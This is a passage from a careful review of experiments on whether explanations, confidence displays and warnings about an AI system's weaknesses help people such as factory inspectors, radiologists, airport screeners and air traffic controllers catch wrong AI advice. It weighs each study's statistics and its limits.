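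One group saw only the forecast. A second saw SHAP attributions, shown as a colour for each of 112 data points (four series of 28 days). A third saw what the model would have forecast for the previous four weeks next to what had happened. The fourth saw a contrastive explanation, a small change in the data that would have reversed the forecast.

| Display | Trust rating (1 to 5, adjusted for participants' background) | Switched to the AI's forecast after disagreeing |
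|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 4.00 | 144 of 232 (62%) |
| SHAP attributions | 3.93 | 123 of 244 (50%) |
| Past forecasts | 4.05 | 128 of 215 (60%) |
| Contrastive explanation | 4.19 | 130 of 228 (57%) |

The contrastive version received the highest trust rating, but people who saw it switched to its forecasts less often than people who saw no explanation. The only significant difference in trust was between the contrastive and SHAP versions. The differences in switching were not significant (p = 0.11), so the trial does not establish that explanations reduced reliance. Still, the questionnaire results could mislead a designer into expecting the contrastive explanation to increase reliance.

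These counts combine right and wrong forecasts, so they cannot show whether less switching was an improvement. Participants who switched in fewer than half of their disagreements averaged 13.1 correct answers out of 20, counting first and final answers, against 11.5 for those who switched in more than half. This hints that switching less helped, but people who forecast well also have less reason to switch.

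The display of past forecasts comes closest to the performance record that Lee and See recommend showing. But the model had trained on those weeks, so the past forecasts probably looked better than new ones would. To show operators a track record, a control room would need to use forecasts that the system made before the outcome was known.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Jenytin's participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Researchers use this order to measure reliance, and some also recommend it as a safeguard because it makes people think about the case first. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), deciding first reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

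In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) independently varied when participants saw an AI's prediction and whether it came with an explanation. In an online experiment, 298 people used grades, family background and tuition debts to judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others gave their own answer first. In each group, some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction.

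Deciding first increased over-reliance, raising the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6 (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to advice about it, but this is a guess and conflicts with the results of the two earlier studies.

The order also changed how explanations affected reported trust. People who decided first reported higher trust with an explanation than without one (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), while those who saw the prediction immediately reported lower trust with an explanation (3.09 against 3.25).

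This experiment gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers chose at random which answers the AI would get wrong, then picked the facts that best supported whatever it had predicted, so participants had no systematic weakness to discover. The finding about order is more important for operators. Two-step tests such as Schemmer and colleagues' may overstate or understate how operators respond when the forecast is already on the screen, and the evidence is mixed on which.

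*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis from the same group, examined when people give up their first answer. It covers 283 people who did the student task and gave their own answer first, and some of its data are from the same experiment. The AI's advice came with no explanation, highlighted facts, a bar chart or a written text. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. They could therefore tell right advice from wrong to some extent, although these figures include the people who saw no explanation.

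The effect of written explanations differed greatly with participants' experience of AI. Those with none switched in 76.7 per cent of cases when the text supported a right answer and in 73.3 per cent when it supported a wrong one. For those with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 per cent. Bar charts misled the experienced group more than text did, and this group switched in 53.0 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 59.0 per cent when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the texts and bar charts came with a different AI model from the highlighting, so the subgroup differences are only possibilities to test in a later experiment.

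The timing data are more solid. In 44.8 per cent of cases people spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer and any explanation. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. For some participants, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, in a case where they and the AI already agreed. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. The study suggests that people look least carefully at an explanation when they already agree with the AI. In a control room, an operator and a forecast can agree and both be wrong, for instance because both depend on the same stale feed.

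### Confidence figures and prose

An AI system can display a confidence level with its advice, with or without reasons. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared showing confidence and giving reasons in experiments with science and engineering students. The paper first appeared in April 2026 and was revised in November.

In a preliminary experiment, 27 students solved picture puzzles by choosing the missing panel from eight options. They answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 per cent) with the explanation. Confidence barely changed with the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

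The main puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20, and each student attempted ten puzzles. One group worked alone and solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles. Each of the other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each of the eight options. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

Students who read a fluent explanation corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors (13 of 80), while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent (30 of 80). Each group had 20 students, and each student faced four errors. The test in the November version, which compares all four groups with AI help, gives p = 0.055, so the evidence that fluent explanations make errors harder to notice and that probabilities make them easier to notice is weaker than the gap suggests.

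This p-value means that if the display made no difference, chance would still produce differences at least this large in about one experiment in 18. The usual threshold for significance is one in 20, so the result falls just short. That does not show that the displays work equally well, especially with groups this small. The test also can show only that there is a difference somewhere among the four groups, not that prose and probabilities differ from each other.

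The two groups also used different AI systems, so even a smaller p-value would not have shown that the difference between them came from the form of explanation. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with prose, while DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, supplied those with probabilities. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each system so that both would be wrong 40% of the time, and the errors may have been easier to correct in one set. The probabilities also showed students which option the AI ranked second, which may have helped them find the right panel when its first choice was wrong.

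These students corrected more errors with probabilities than with prose, but overall accuracy hardly differed, at 60.5 per cent with probabilities and 57.0 per cent with prose. The results do not establish that confidence figures work better than prose, but they justify a larger experiment using the same puzzles and the same AI.

The probabilities contained information that the students failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated how often a simple rule would have been right. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its top probability is more than ten percentage points above the next, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, well above both the students and the AI (60 per cent). Cohen and colleagues set the threshold before examining the students' performance, but did not test the rule on new participants.

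On LSAT questions, prose did best. Eighty students answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again wrong on four.

| Display | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

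These differences are significant (p < 0.001), and only the group with AI-written explanations did better than the AI alone. Participants could check the explanation's argument against the question. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, so participants could read about the alternatives as well as the chosen answer. That fits Pham and colleagues' theory that people catch more errors when an explanation includes other possibilities. The probabilities, by contrast, were the model's own estimates of its confidence, and were often very high when it was wrong.

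The LSAT result may not generalise even to similar questions. In a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems. Performance was no better with a summary of the AI's reasoning than with the answer alone. Even in Cohen and colleagues' most successful group, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

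A confidence figure helps people catch errors only if it tends to be lower on wrong answers, just as reasons help only if they look worse on wrong answers. DCNet's probabilities met this condition well enough for the simple rule to work. A forecasting tool that reported 95 per cent confidence on every forecast would not meet it, however clearly it displayed the number.

### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

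The best evidence for explanations comes from people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees had up to 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map marking where the AI had detected a possible defect. In the other experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one, again with either a score alone or a score and a heat map.

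Balanced accuracy, the main measure, is the average of the share of defective boards (or diseased lungs) that people identified and the share of sound ones that they passed. It prevents someone from scoring well by approving everything.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
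| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

With heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, without taking longer. This is what we would expect if explanations help people judge AI advice. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent. The workers were experienced, used an interface modelled on their usual one and received their normal pay, so the result is hard to dismiss as a product of laboratory conditions.

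The published rates imply that the AI misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Many workers judged each of those five boards, so the heat maps very probably helped with these errors, but it is less certain that they would help as much with others.

The radiologists' overall improvement was also significant, but it came from a different change in behaviour. With the heat map, they found lesions at the same rate but raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing about 77 per cent of healthy X-rays instead of 68. They also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, of which there were about five in the 50 X-rays. On average, each radiologist followed about 4.4 more right predictions with the heat maps and accepted 0.3 more wrong ones. The heat maps would have done net harm only if accepting a wrong prediction were more than about 13 times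 as harmful as rejecting a right one.

That trade-off is worthwhile in most settings, so the increase in over-reliance alone does not make this experiment evidence against explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of wider medical research, also found mixed results: explanations and displays of uncertainty were prominent features in 53 studies, with both good and bad effects.

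### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast comes from how easily people could check the explanation. Factory workers had an image of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, and the heat map showed them where to compare the two, so a missing component was obvious. A heat map around a shadow on a lung does not make the shadow obvious, and people cannot tell from three facts about a student's grades whether she will graduate. This matches Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. The LSAT results fit too, though Kim and colleagues' participants could also have checked some of what they read and mostly seem not to have.

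Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory employees, and defect detection by about 11 points in both groups. The task involves comparing two pictures, which anyone can do. Radiologists with an average of 13.5 years' experience still accepted more wrong predictions when they saw a heat map. Expertise should matter more when checking the AI's advice requires knowledge that is not on the screen, as it usually does for an air traffic controller, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

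The AI's error rate can change an experiment's overall result even if people behave identically. Suppose that an explanation always has the effect it had on the radiologists, so that people follow 9.7 percentage points more of the right predictions and overrule 6.9 points fewer of the wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the explanation adds about eight correct decisions per hundred. If it is wrong in 40 per cent, as in Jenytin's trial and Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the explanation adds only about three. Above 58 per cent, it reduces the number of correct decisions. People would probably behave differently with a less accurate system, but the difference in error rates alone is enough to make one experiment look encouraging and another disappointing.

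Workflow matters too, as the reversal in trust ratings in Spillner and colleagues' 2026 experiment shows. Studies also differ in what they compare an explanation with. Bansal and colleagues' control group already saw the AI's confidence, which left less for an explanation to add. The Siemens workers in the control group also saw a score, but nothing showed them where on the board to look.

### Rare errors and divided attention

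In the student and hospital-bed tasks and the puzzles, the AI was wrong in 27 to 40 per cent of cases. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, but an operator may accept hundreds of good forecasts before a bad one arrives, and may have stopped reading the explanations by then. The AI in the Siemens experiment erred on only 2.5 per cent of boards, but the experiment lasted just 35 minutes. Senoner and colleagues also note that defects and lesions were more common in their images than in the participants' daily work.

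All of these experiments presented one case at a time and asked for a decision on it. In a control room, the operator first has to notice that a forecast needs attention, perhaps while talking to a pilot or dealing with another alarm. The circuit-board task had a time limit of about ten seconds per image, but no interruptions. In the student task, people with nothing else to do often spent less than five seconds on the advice. A busy operator may well spend less time on it, but laboratory studies of single cases cannot measure how much less.

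Other differences could make operators better at catching errors. Operators see every day how forecasts turn out, whereas participants in the student task learned their scores only at the end. Operators can also check a forecast by opening another display, such as a camera feed or radar screen, telephoning a colleague or waiting ten minutes for new data. Participants in these experiments could do none of this, and some who accepted a wrong answer might have checked it if they had been able to.

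## Experiments on simulated traffic, routing and control tasks

Simulated control tasks are closer to an operator's job than questions about flats or students are. The participant sees several displays at once, can compare the AI's output with other data on the screen and has to choose an action. However, most participants were students or online workers who had learned the task that day. The main exceptions are a group of airport security screeners and three motorway traffic managers.

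### What reliability does without any explanation

Some motorways use traffic lights on their entry ramps to control the rate at which cars join the main road. In *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017), students set these lights with help from a computer. They saw a map, a graph of recent traffic on the ramp, and the computer's suggestion to raise, lower or keep the rate. The suggestion was right 25 per cent of the time in one half of the experiment and 81 per cent in the other. The students received no feedback on their answers.

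Participants were between 87 and 96 per cent accurate in every condition, better than the computer. They mostly ignored the unreliable computer's suggestions, but Morar and Baber conclude that participants tended to accept the reliable computer's suggestions even when they were wrong.

The full account of the experiment, in Morar's thesis *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (2018), makes that conclusion look too strong. Twenty-three undergraduates took part, and the analysis covers 19 of them. With the reliable computer, they averaged 94 per cent correct. The computer was wrong in about 19 per cent of those trials, so the students accepted at most about a third of its wrong suggestions. Some students did agree with the computer slightly more often than it was right, which suggests a degree of automation bias.

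The agreement rates are consistent with perfectly calibrated reliance on the computer but do not establish it. The typical student agreed with the computer in 25 per cent of trials when it was right 25 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent when it was right 81 per cent of the time. A student who ignored the suggestions and always worked out the correct answer from the graph would produce the same figures.

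Agreement rose by 56 percentage points here only because more of the suggestions were right. So if operators agree with an explained system 12 points more often than with an unexplained one, the difference can't be attributed to the explanation unless both systems were right equally often.

As a form of explanation, the computer gave a reason for its suggestion in half of the trials, and the student also had to give a reason for their own answer. This had no effect on how often students agreed with the computer. It raised the median decision time from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds and, with the reliable computer, slightly lowered accuracy. Students always read and gave reasons in the same trials, so it is unclear which caused the delay or the errors. Morar also found that it made no difference whether students answered before or after seeing the suggestion, although the published abstract reports that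 the order did affect performance. This null result adds to the already mixed evidence on deciding first.

An earlier experiment in the thesis shows a kind of error that reasons are unlikely to expose. Before accepting a suggestion, sixteen students and three professional traffic managers from a control room in Grenoble had to check that it fitted the traffic graph and that all four panels on the screen referred to the same ramp. The professionals got 97 to 100 per cent of the trials right. Thirteen of the students did less well. They were good at spotting suggestions that did not fit the graph, but when the suggestion fitted and the panels showed different ramps, they answered correctly in only about one trial in eight.

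These students had checked the computer's logic but not whether its data belonged to the case in front of them, although the instructions told them to check both. Eye tracking worked for only seven of the students, but it fits this account because the weaker ones spent much more time on the graph than on the panels that identified the ramp. As with the stale feed, a displayed reason would have come from the same mismatched data and would have looked fine. Three professionals are too few to show that experience protects against this mistake.

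A third experiment compared two layouts of a ramp-control display. The 24 participants, who had no traffic experience, received suggestions that were right 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Placing related information close together cut the median decision time from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds, with no significant loss of accuracy overall. With this layout, however, participants were 85 per cent accurate when the suggestions were least reliable and 95 per cent accurate when they were most reliable. With the older layout, accuracy did not vary significantly with the reliability of the suggestions. Morar tentatively suggests that a very well-integrated display may make people complacent. Adding an explanation to a control-room screen also changes its layout, so some of the apparent effect of the explanation may come from the new layout.

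### Distrusting a plan and still failing to repair it

In the ramp experiments, people chose one of three actions, but dispatchers more often receive a whole plan and have to find the bad parts. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, gave 247 online workers a task of this kind, in which they assigned trucks to delivery regions to maximise earnings. In each of four rounds, a different simulated aid proposed a plan worth 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent of the best achievable total. Participants could revise the plan, and then rated how much they trusted the aid.

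Participants trusted the perfect aid significantly more than the worst one, and when they ranked the four aids at the end, their favourite was on average more accurate than the ones they put near the bottom. But in any one round, the aid's accuracy accounted for only 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the variation in trust. The participants' final plans were significantly worse with each of the three imperfect aids than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a given value and adjust it too little.

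People could know an aid was poor and still do worse with its advice because a trust rating is one judgement about the aid as a whole, whereas repairing a plan takes many judgements about its parts. If a proposed plan has ten truck assignments and four are wrong, a dispatcher who trusts the aid at exactly 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated but still doesn't know which four to change. In the terms used earlier, she has calibration without resolution. If she finds and corrects two of the errors, she finishes with eight correct assignments, when she might have had nine had she planned without the proposal.

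The participants rated each aid after they had settled on a plan, so some of their distrust may also have formed too late to affect the plan.

The experiment does not prove that anchoring happened. Nobody planned without an aid, so the comparison is always with a perfect proposal, which participants could simply leave unchanged. Worse aids would lead to worse final plans even without anchoring, because they give less help. To show harm, the researchers would have needed to find that people did worse with the 40 per cent aid than on their own. The link between the aid's accuracy and the quality of the final plan also weakened, and was no longer significant in the last two rounds. Trust fell over the same period, and people may have begun to check more.

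Participants who called themselves familiar with algorithms trusted the aids more (r = 0.25) and planned worse (r = −0.34). The same was true of those who said they knew about route planning. The participants were online workers describing themselves, and professional dispatchers may be quite different, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who feel familiar with a tool are more likely to catch its errors.

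Before the first round, participants saw one of four introductions to the aids: no account of how they worked, a short text, a flowchart, or worked tables with notes. Frame and colleagues expected the more detailed accounts to raise trust, but they report only which version people liked and felt they understood. The text scored highest for understanding (1.77 on a scale from −3 to 3) and the flowchart lowest (1.21). The three explanations were all global, meaning that they described how the aid searched for a good plan in general, so a participant could understand them and still not know which truck the aid had sent to the wrong region.

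### Telling people where the system fails

It may be more useful to tell people in advance where the system goes wrong. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which participants supervised a changing process with AI support. One group learned about a specific weakness of the AI, and another used the same AI without the warning. The second experiment was more demanding and included a third group that worked without AI.

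The people who knew about the weakness performed better, particularly when the AI erred. After using the AI, they trusted it as much as the unwarned group did, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the benefit of the warning, or the harm in the truck task. In the demanding version, AI support was better than working manually.

This is different from explaining each output, although Rieger and colleagues call both the warning and the AI that came with it "explainable". An invented example shows why it can work so well. Suppose a delay forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts, 150 of them in fog, and gets 100 wrong, 80 of them in fog. Its error rate is then 53 per cent in fog (80 of 150) and 2.4 per cent otherwise (20 of 850). An operator who knows this can check the 150 forecasts made in fog and have the chance to catch 80 of the 100 errors. She can see the fog for herself, so she does not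 have to read anything while the traffic is moving or judge whether a reason sounds plausible.

The method works only if the errors follow a pattern, developers have found that pattern, and operators can recognise the condition when it arises. It does not help with the other 20 errors, and an operator who has learned to worry about fog might become less careful on clear days. The content of the warning probably matters as well. Rieger and colleagues told people where to expect the next error. Dzindolet and colleagues instead told students why a soldier detector might err, which made its past mistakes understandable, and the students came to rely on it more, including when they should not have.

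### Reasons for each recommendation

The clearest test of attaching reasons to individual recommendations used a military task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Rain and other conditions could change all three. An aid recommended one of the two vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. Students had 25 seconds to decide, and learned after each mission whether they and the aid had been right.

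For half of the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighed the three criteria. For the other half, it also showed the score the aid gave each vehicle, the conditions it had taken into account and how much each condition had changed the score. Students could then see the aid's errors in its calculation. For example, if the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the calculation. Some correct recommendations also contained a harmless error, so that students could not simply reject the aid's advice whenever they saw an error.

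| | Weights only | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Students who saw the calculation accepted more correct recommendations, decided faster and reported more trust. They did not catch significantly more errors. They made about four more correct decisions per 100 missions, nearly all by accepting advice they would otherwise have rejected.

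When shown the calculation, students accepted more right advice but no more wrong advice, so they became better at telling the two apart. They chose correctly in about 86 or 87 per cent of missions, compared with 75 per cent for the aid alone and about 83 per cent for the students when they practised without it. The practice came before the main test, so experience may explain some of the students' improvement. With the weights alone, they were also correct about 83 per cent of the time, so the aid may not have improved their accuracy when it was unexplained.

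On average, the full calculation did not help students reject wrong recommendations, which is what control rooms most want from it. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the evidence of error was on the screen. Perhaps some of them used the calculation to check the recommendations while others found it reassuring, and the two effects cancelled out. The averages can't show whether this happened.

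Other experiments with the same kind of task have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people rejected fewer wrong recommendations when they had fuller displays. In a 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, fuller displays helped people reject wrong advice from an aid they knew to be unreliable, but not from one they knew to be reliable. People seem to study the reasons when they already expect errors. This is discouraging for operators, because a tool adopted in a control room will usually be reliable.

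About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate and students plainly used them, but seeing them made no difference to overall performance. When the aid was highly confident, students accepted more of its right recommendations than when it was somewhat confident (91 against 87 per cent) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64 against 74 per cent), and the gains and losses balanced.

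A "somewhat confident" recommendation was still right more often than not, so the label gave students a reason to check it more carefully but not to choose the other vehicle. Careful checking should have helped most when the full calculation was displayed, but it did not. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the aircraft. Confidence information reduced automation bias in that experiment, but the aid's low-confidence advice was right only a quarter of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it without examining anything.

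In the drone study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw explanations abandoned far more of their own correct judgements than those who did not. The participants knew something about AI but did not need a background in drones or security.

Chance could easily have produced the gap in relative self-reliance between the dashboard and the conversation (0.29 against 0.11). With 19 people in each group and the published spread of scores, the gap has a standard error of about 0.12. The gap between the conversation and no explanation is far too large to attribute to chance. People rated the conversation as more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), but rated their understanding almost the same for both.

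Differences between the two studies could explain why one set of explanations was mildly helpful and the other harmed people's own judgement. The students choosing vehicles could compare the aid's calculation with a map on the same screen, and they learned after every mission whether they had been right. The drone participants read about features of network traffic that few of them could have judged independently. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the alerts so that the system's confidence did not indicate its accuracy, and included some on which it was confident but wrong. This forced people to rely on the explanations, but it also removed a cue that a well-built system would provide.

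### Pointing at the wrong place

Airport scanners can draw a red frame around anything in a bag that might be explosive. The frame shows where the detector found something suspicious but not why, so it isn't a full explanation. Many explanations in control rooms include a similar marker, such as a coloured stretch of road or a highlighted power line.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each had 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-ray images of bags. A simulated detector that looked only for explosives framed three-quarters of the bombs and drew 32 false frames in bags without a bomb. For one group of screeners, all the false frames were in harmless bags. For another, they were all in bags with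 a gun or knife outside the frame. A third group saw a mixture.

Screeners missed more knives when some of the frames marked the wrong part of a bag that contained a weapon. The difference was about 8 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for it is moderate (p = 0.04 for the second group and 0.02 for the third, each compared with the first). Only half of the knife images in the second group and a quarter in the third had a misplaced frame, so the effect on those images was probably larger than the average difference. Detection of guns, which are easier to see, fell less. Detection of bombs was 90 to 93 per cent in all three groups.

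The screeners recognised most of the false frames as false but still missed the knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest that people may stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. Pham and colleagues' account of narrowed attention would predict this, and also that trust would not differ between the groups. All three groups rated their trust in the detector at about 3 out of 7.

The misses occurred even though the researchers had warned every screener that a frame could be a false alarm with a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag. Unlike fog, this weakness gave screeners no sign of which frames to suspect, so they could follow the warning only by searching every framed bag to the end. Huegli and colleagues instead recommend sending every framed bag to a second search, whatever the first screener thinks of the frame.

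*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes two experiments in which highlights did serve as the AI's explanation. Participants looked for faulty bars in a simulated chocolate factory. The AI gave a verdict on every mould, and for half of the experiment it also highlighted an area to justify that verdict. Highlights made people faster. They helped when they marked the real fault, and did harm when they marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere.

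In that last case the AI's verdict of "faulty" was correct but its explanation was wrong. Most experiments on explained AI sort cases by whether the forecast was right, so they would count this one as a success, but it may not be one for an operator. If the AI forecasts congestion correctly but highlights the wrong junction, a crew sent there will be in the wrong place when the queue forms.

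## Air traffic controllers and explained forecasts of runway exits and take-off delays

Two studies come closest to addressing whether explanations make controllers believe wrong forecasts. In one, an AI system forecast where landing aircraft would leave the runway; in the other, how late flights would take off. Both are forecasts in the strict sense, because they can soon be checked against what the aircraft does.

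### Why the exit matters

A landing aircraft occupies the runway until it turns off at one of several exits, and the next arrival is usually already on final approach. If an aircraft rolls past its usual exit and needs another 30 seconds to reach the next one, the aircraft behind, flying at 140 knots, covers almost 1.2 nautical miles, more than a third of a 3-mile gap. If the first aircraft is still on the runway when the second is about to touch down, the second must abandon its landing, climb away and try again.

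In an off-nominal exit, the aircraft leaves the runway somewhere controllers don't expect. It may have approached too fast or braked poorly on a wet surface, or the pilots may have chosen an exit closer to their gate. The exit can affect what the controller has to do next. In the northern part of Atlanta's airport, for example, arrivals must either cross a second runway used for departures or take a longer taxiway around its end.

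If an aircraft is forecast to take its usual exit but rolls past it, the next arrival can end up too close behind. Forecasting a late exit for an aircraft that turns off as usual is less serious because it only wastes a little runway capacity. *Prediction of Arrival Runway Occupancy Time and Exit Taxiway Using ADS-B Trajectories* (Hänggi, Waltert and Wilde, 2026) proposes using such forecasts to reduce the spacing between arrivals, which would leave less margin for the first mistake. The paper's model forecast exits with a weighted accuracy of 79.4 per cent and time on the runway with an average error of about 4 seconds.

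### Rare exits are the hard ones to forecast

In *Data-Driven Runway and Taxiway Exits Prediction of Landing Aircraft*, Porcayo, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained models on recorded landings at Atlanta, where arrivals from either direction have three likely exits. The models predicted the right exit for 86 to 89 per cent of aircraft, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.50 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare exits as much weight as common ones.

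The measure is called macro-F1. For each exit it combines precision (the share of forecasts of that exit that were right) with recall (the share of aircraft using that exit that the model identified), and then averages the results over the exits:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely. At a hypothetical airport with three runway exits, where 87 of every 100 aircraft take the same one, a rule that always forecasts that exit is 87 per cent accurate. Its F1 score is 0.93 for the usual exit and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.31. The Atlanta models have a higher macro-F1, but if they also scored about 0.93 on the usual exit, they averaged only between 0.1 and 0.3 on the others. A controller who is told that such a system is "almost 90 per cent accurate" could easily overestimate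 its value for off-nominal landings.

Earlier work had the same weakness. In *A machine learning model to predict runway exit at Vienna airport*, Herrema and colleagues (2019) used data on 54,679 arrivals and separated procedural exits, the ones that airport procedures prescribe, from the rest with 79 per cent accuracy. Porcayo and colleagues note that the model did markedly worse on the non-procedural exits. Woo and colleagues (2022) correctly predicted 80 to 90 per cent of exits for three types of aircraft at Singapore's Changi airport. Hänggi and colleagues report that the Changi model came with explanations from LIME.

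Porcayo and colleagues trace most of the difficulty to overlap between the cases. Two aircraft can have similar approach speeds, sizes, weather and destinations on the airfield but leave by different exits. The researchers do not discuss how this limits explanations. If the model's inputs are nearly the same for two landings, feature attribution gives nearly the same reasons for both forecasts, so the reasons cannot show a controller which forecast is wrong.

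Approach speed mattered most to the Atlanta forecasts overall, so it would probably come first in the list for many landings. A controller can detect a faulty speed input by checking the radar display, but this would not reveal the more common error, in which the speed is correct but the aircraft does not do what was forecast.

A probability might be more useful here. If an aircraft could take either of two exits, a well-calibrated model gives the likelier one perhaps 60 per cent instead of 95, so the controller knows to watch that aircraft. Porcayo and colleagues found their models' probabilities well calibrated. When most landings end at one exit, though, the probabilities can be good on average but poor for the other exits.

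### Trust in an aid that was often wrong

Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI* (explainable AI), tested an aid that forecast the runway exit and showed the three inputs that had contributed most. Across 67 trials, twelve participants used it in off-nominal scenarios with aircraft on final approach. The researchers collected questionnaire answers, behavioural data and physiological measurements. They found that higher perceived transparency led to more trust, and that cognitive load and complacency also rose, even though the aid's accuracy was low.

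Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. If explanations cause complacency when forecasts are poor, they do the opposite of what designers intend. This is the only experiment with explained air traffic forecasts to have found such an effect.

Workload and complacency can rise together because reading three factors takes effort, and a person who spends that effort on the explanation has less left for the aircraft. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected a similar overload in their apartment-price experiments. The students who chose between uninhabited vehicles reported slightly less workload with the fuller display, but they had no other task.

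The main difficulty is that the result concerns *perceived* transparency, which researchers cannot assign at random the way they can assign explanations. People who already trust the aid may call it transparent for that reason, and others give high marks to everything on a questionnaire. Either tendency would make trust rise with perceived transparency even if the explanations had no effect.

The experiment seems to have included a version without explanations. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) write in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that it showed an influence of "the presence of explanations" on brain activity and trust. Sameer Alam is an author of both that paper and the one by Pushparaj and colleagues. A difference in trust between the two versions would be much better evidence that explanations affect trust than a link between two ratings. It still would not show that the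 explanations caused the complacency, which Pushparaj and colleagues connect with perceived transparency.

The 67 trials are not independent, because each person contributed five or six, and someone who trusts the aid in one trial will probably trust it in the next. With 67 independent pairs of ratings, a correlation of 0.24 would be significant at the usual threshold. If the ratings differ mainly from person to person, there are in effect only 12 observations, and the correlation has to reach 0.58.

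People can also trust an aid more without trusting it too much. Suppose people who found the aid opaque rated their trust at 2 out of 5 and people who found it clear rated theirs at 2.5. The second group's trust would still be low, which could be about right for a poor system. In their summary, Pushparaj and colleagues describe the accuracy only as low. Moderate trust was reasonable if the accuracy was 70 per cent, but hardly any was if it was 30 per cent.

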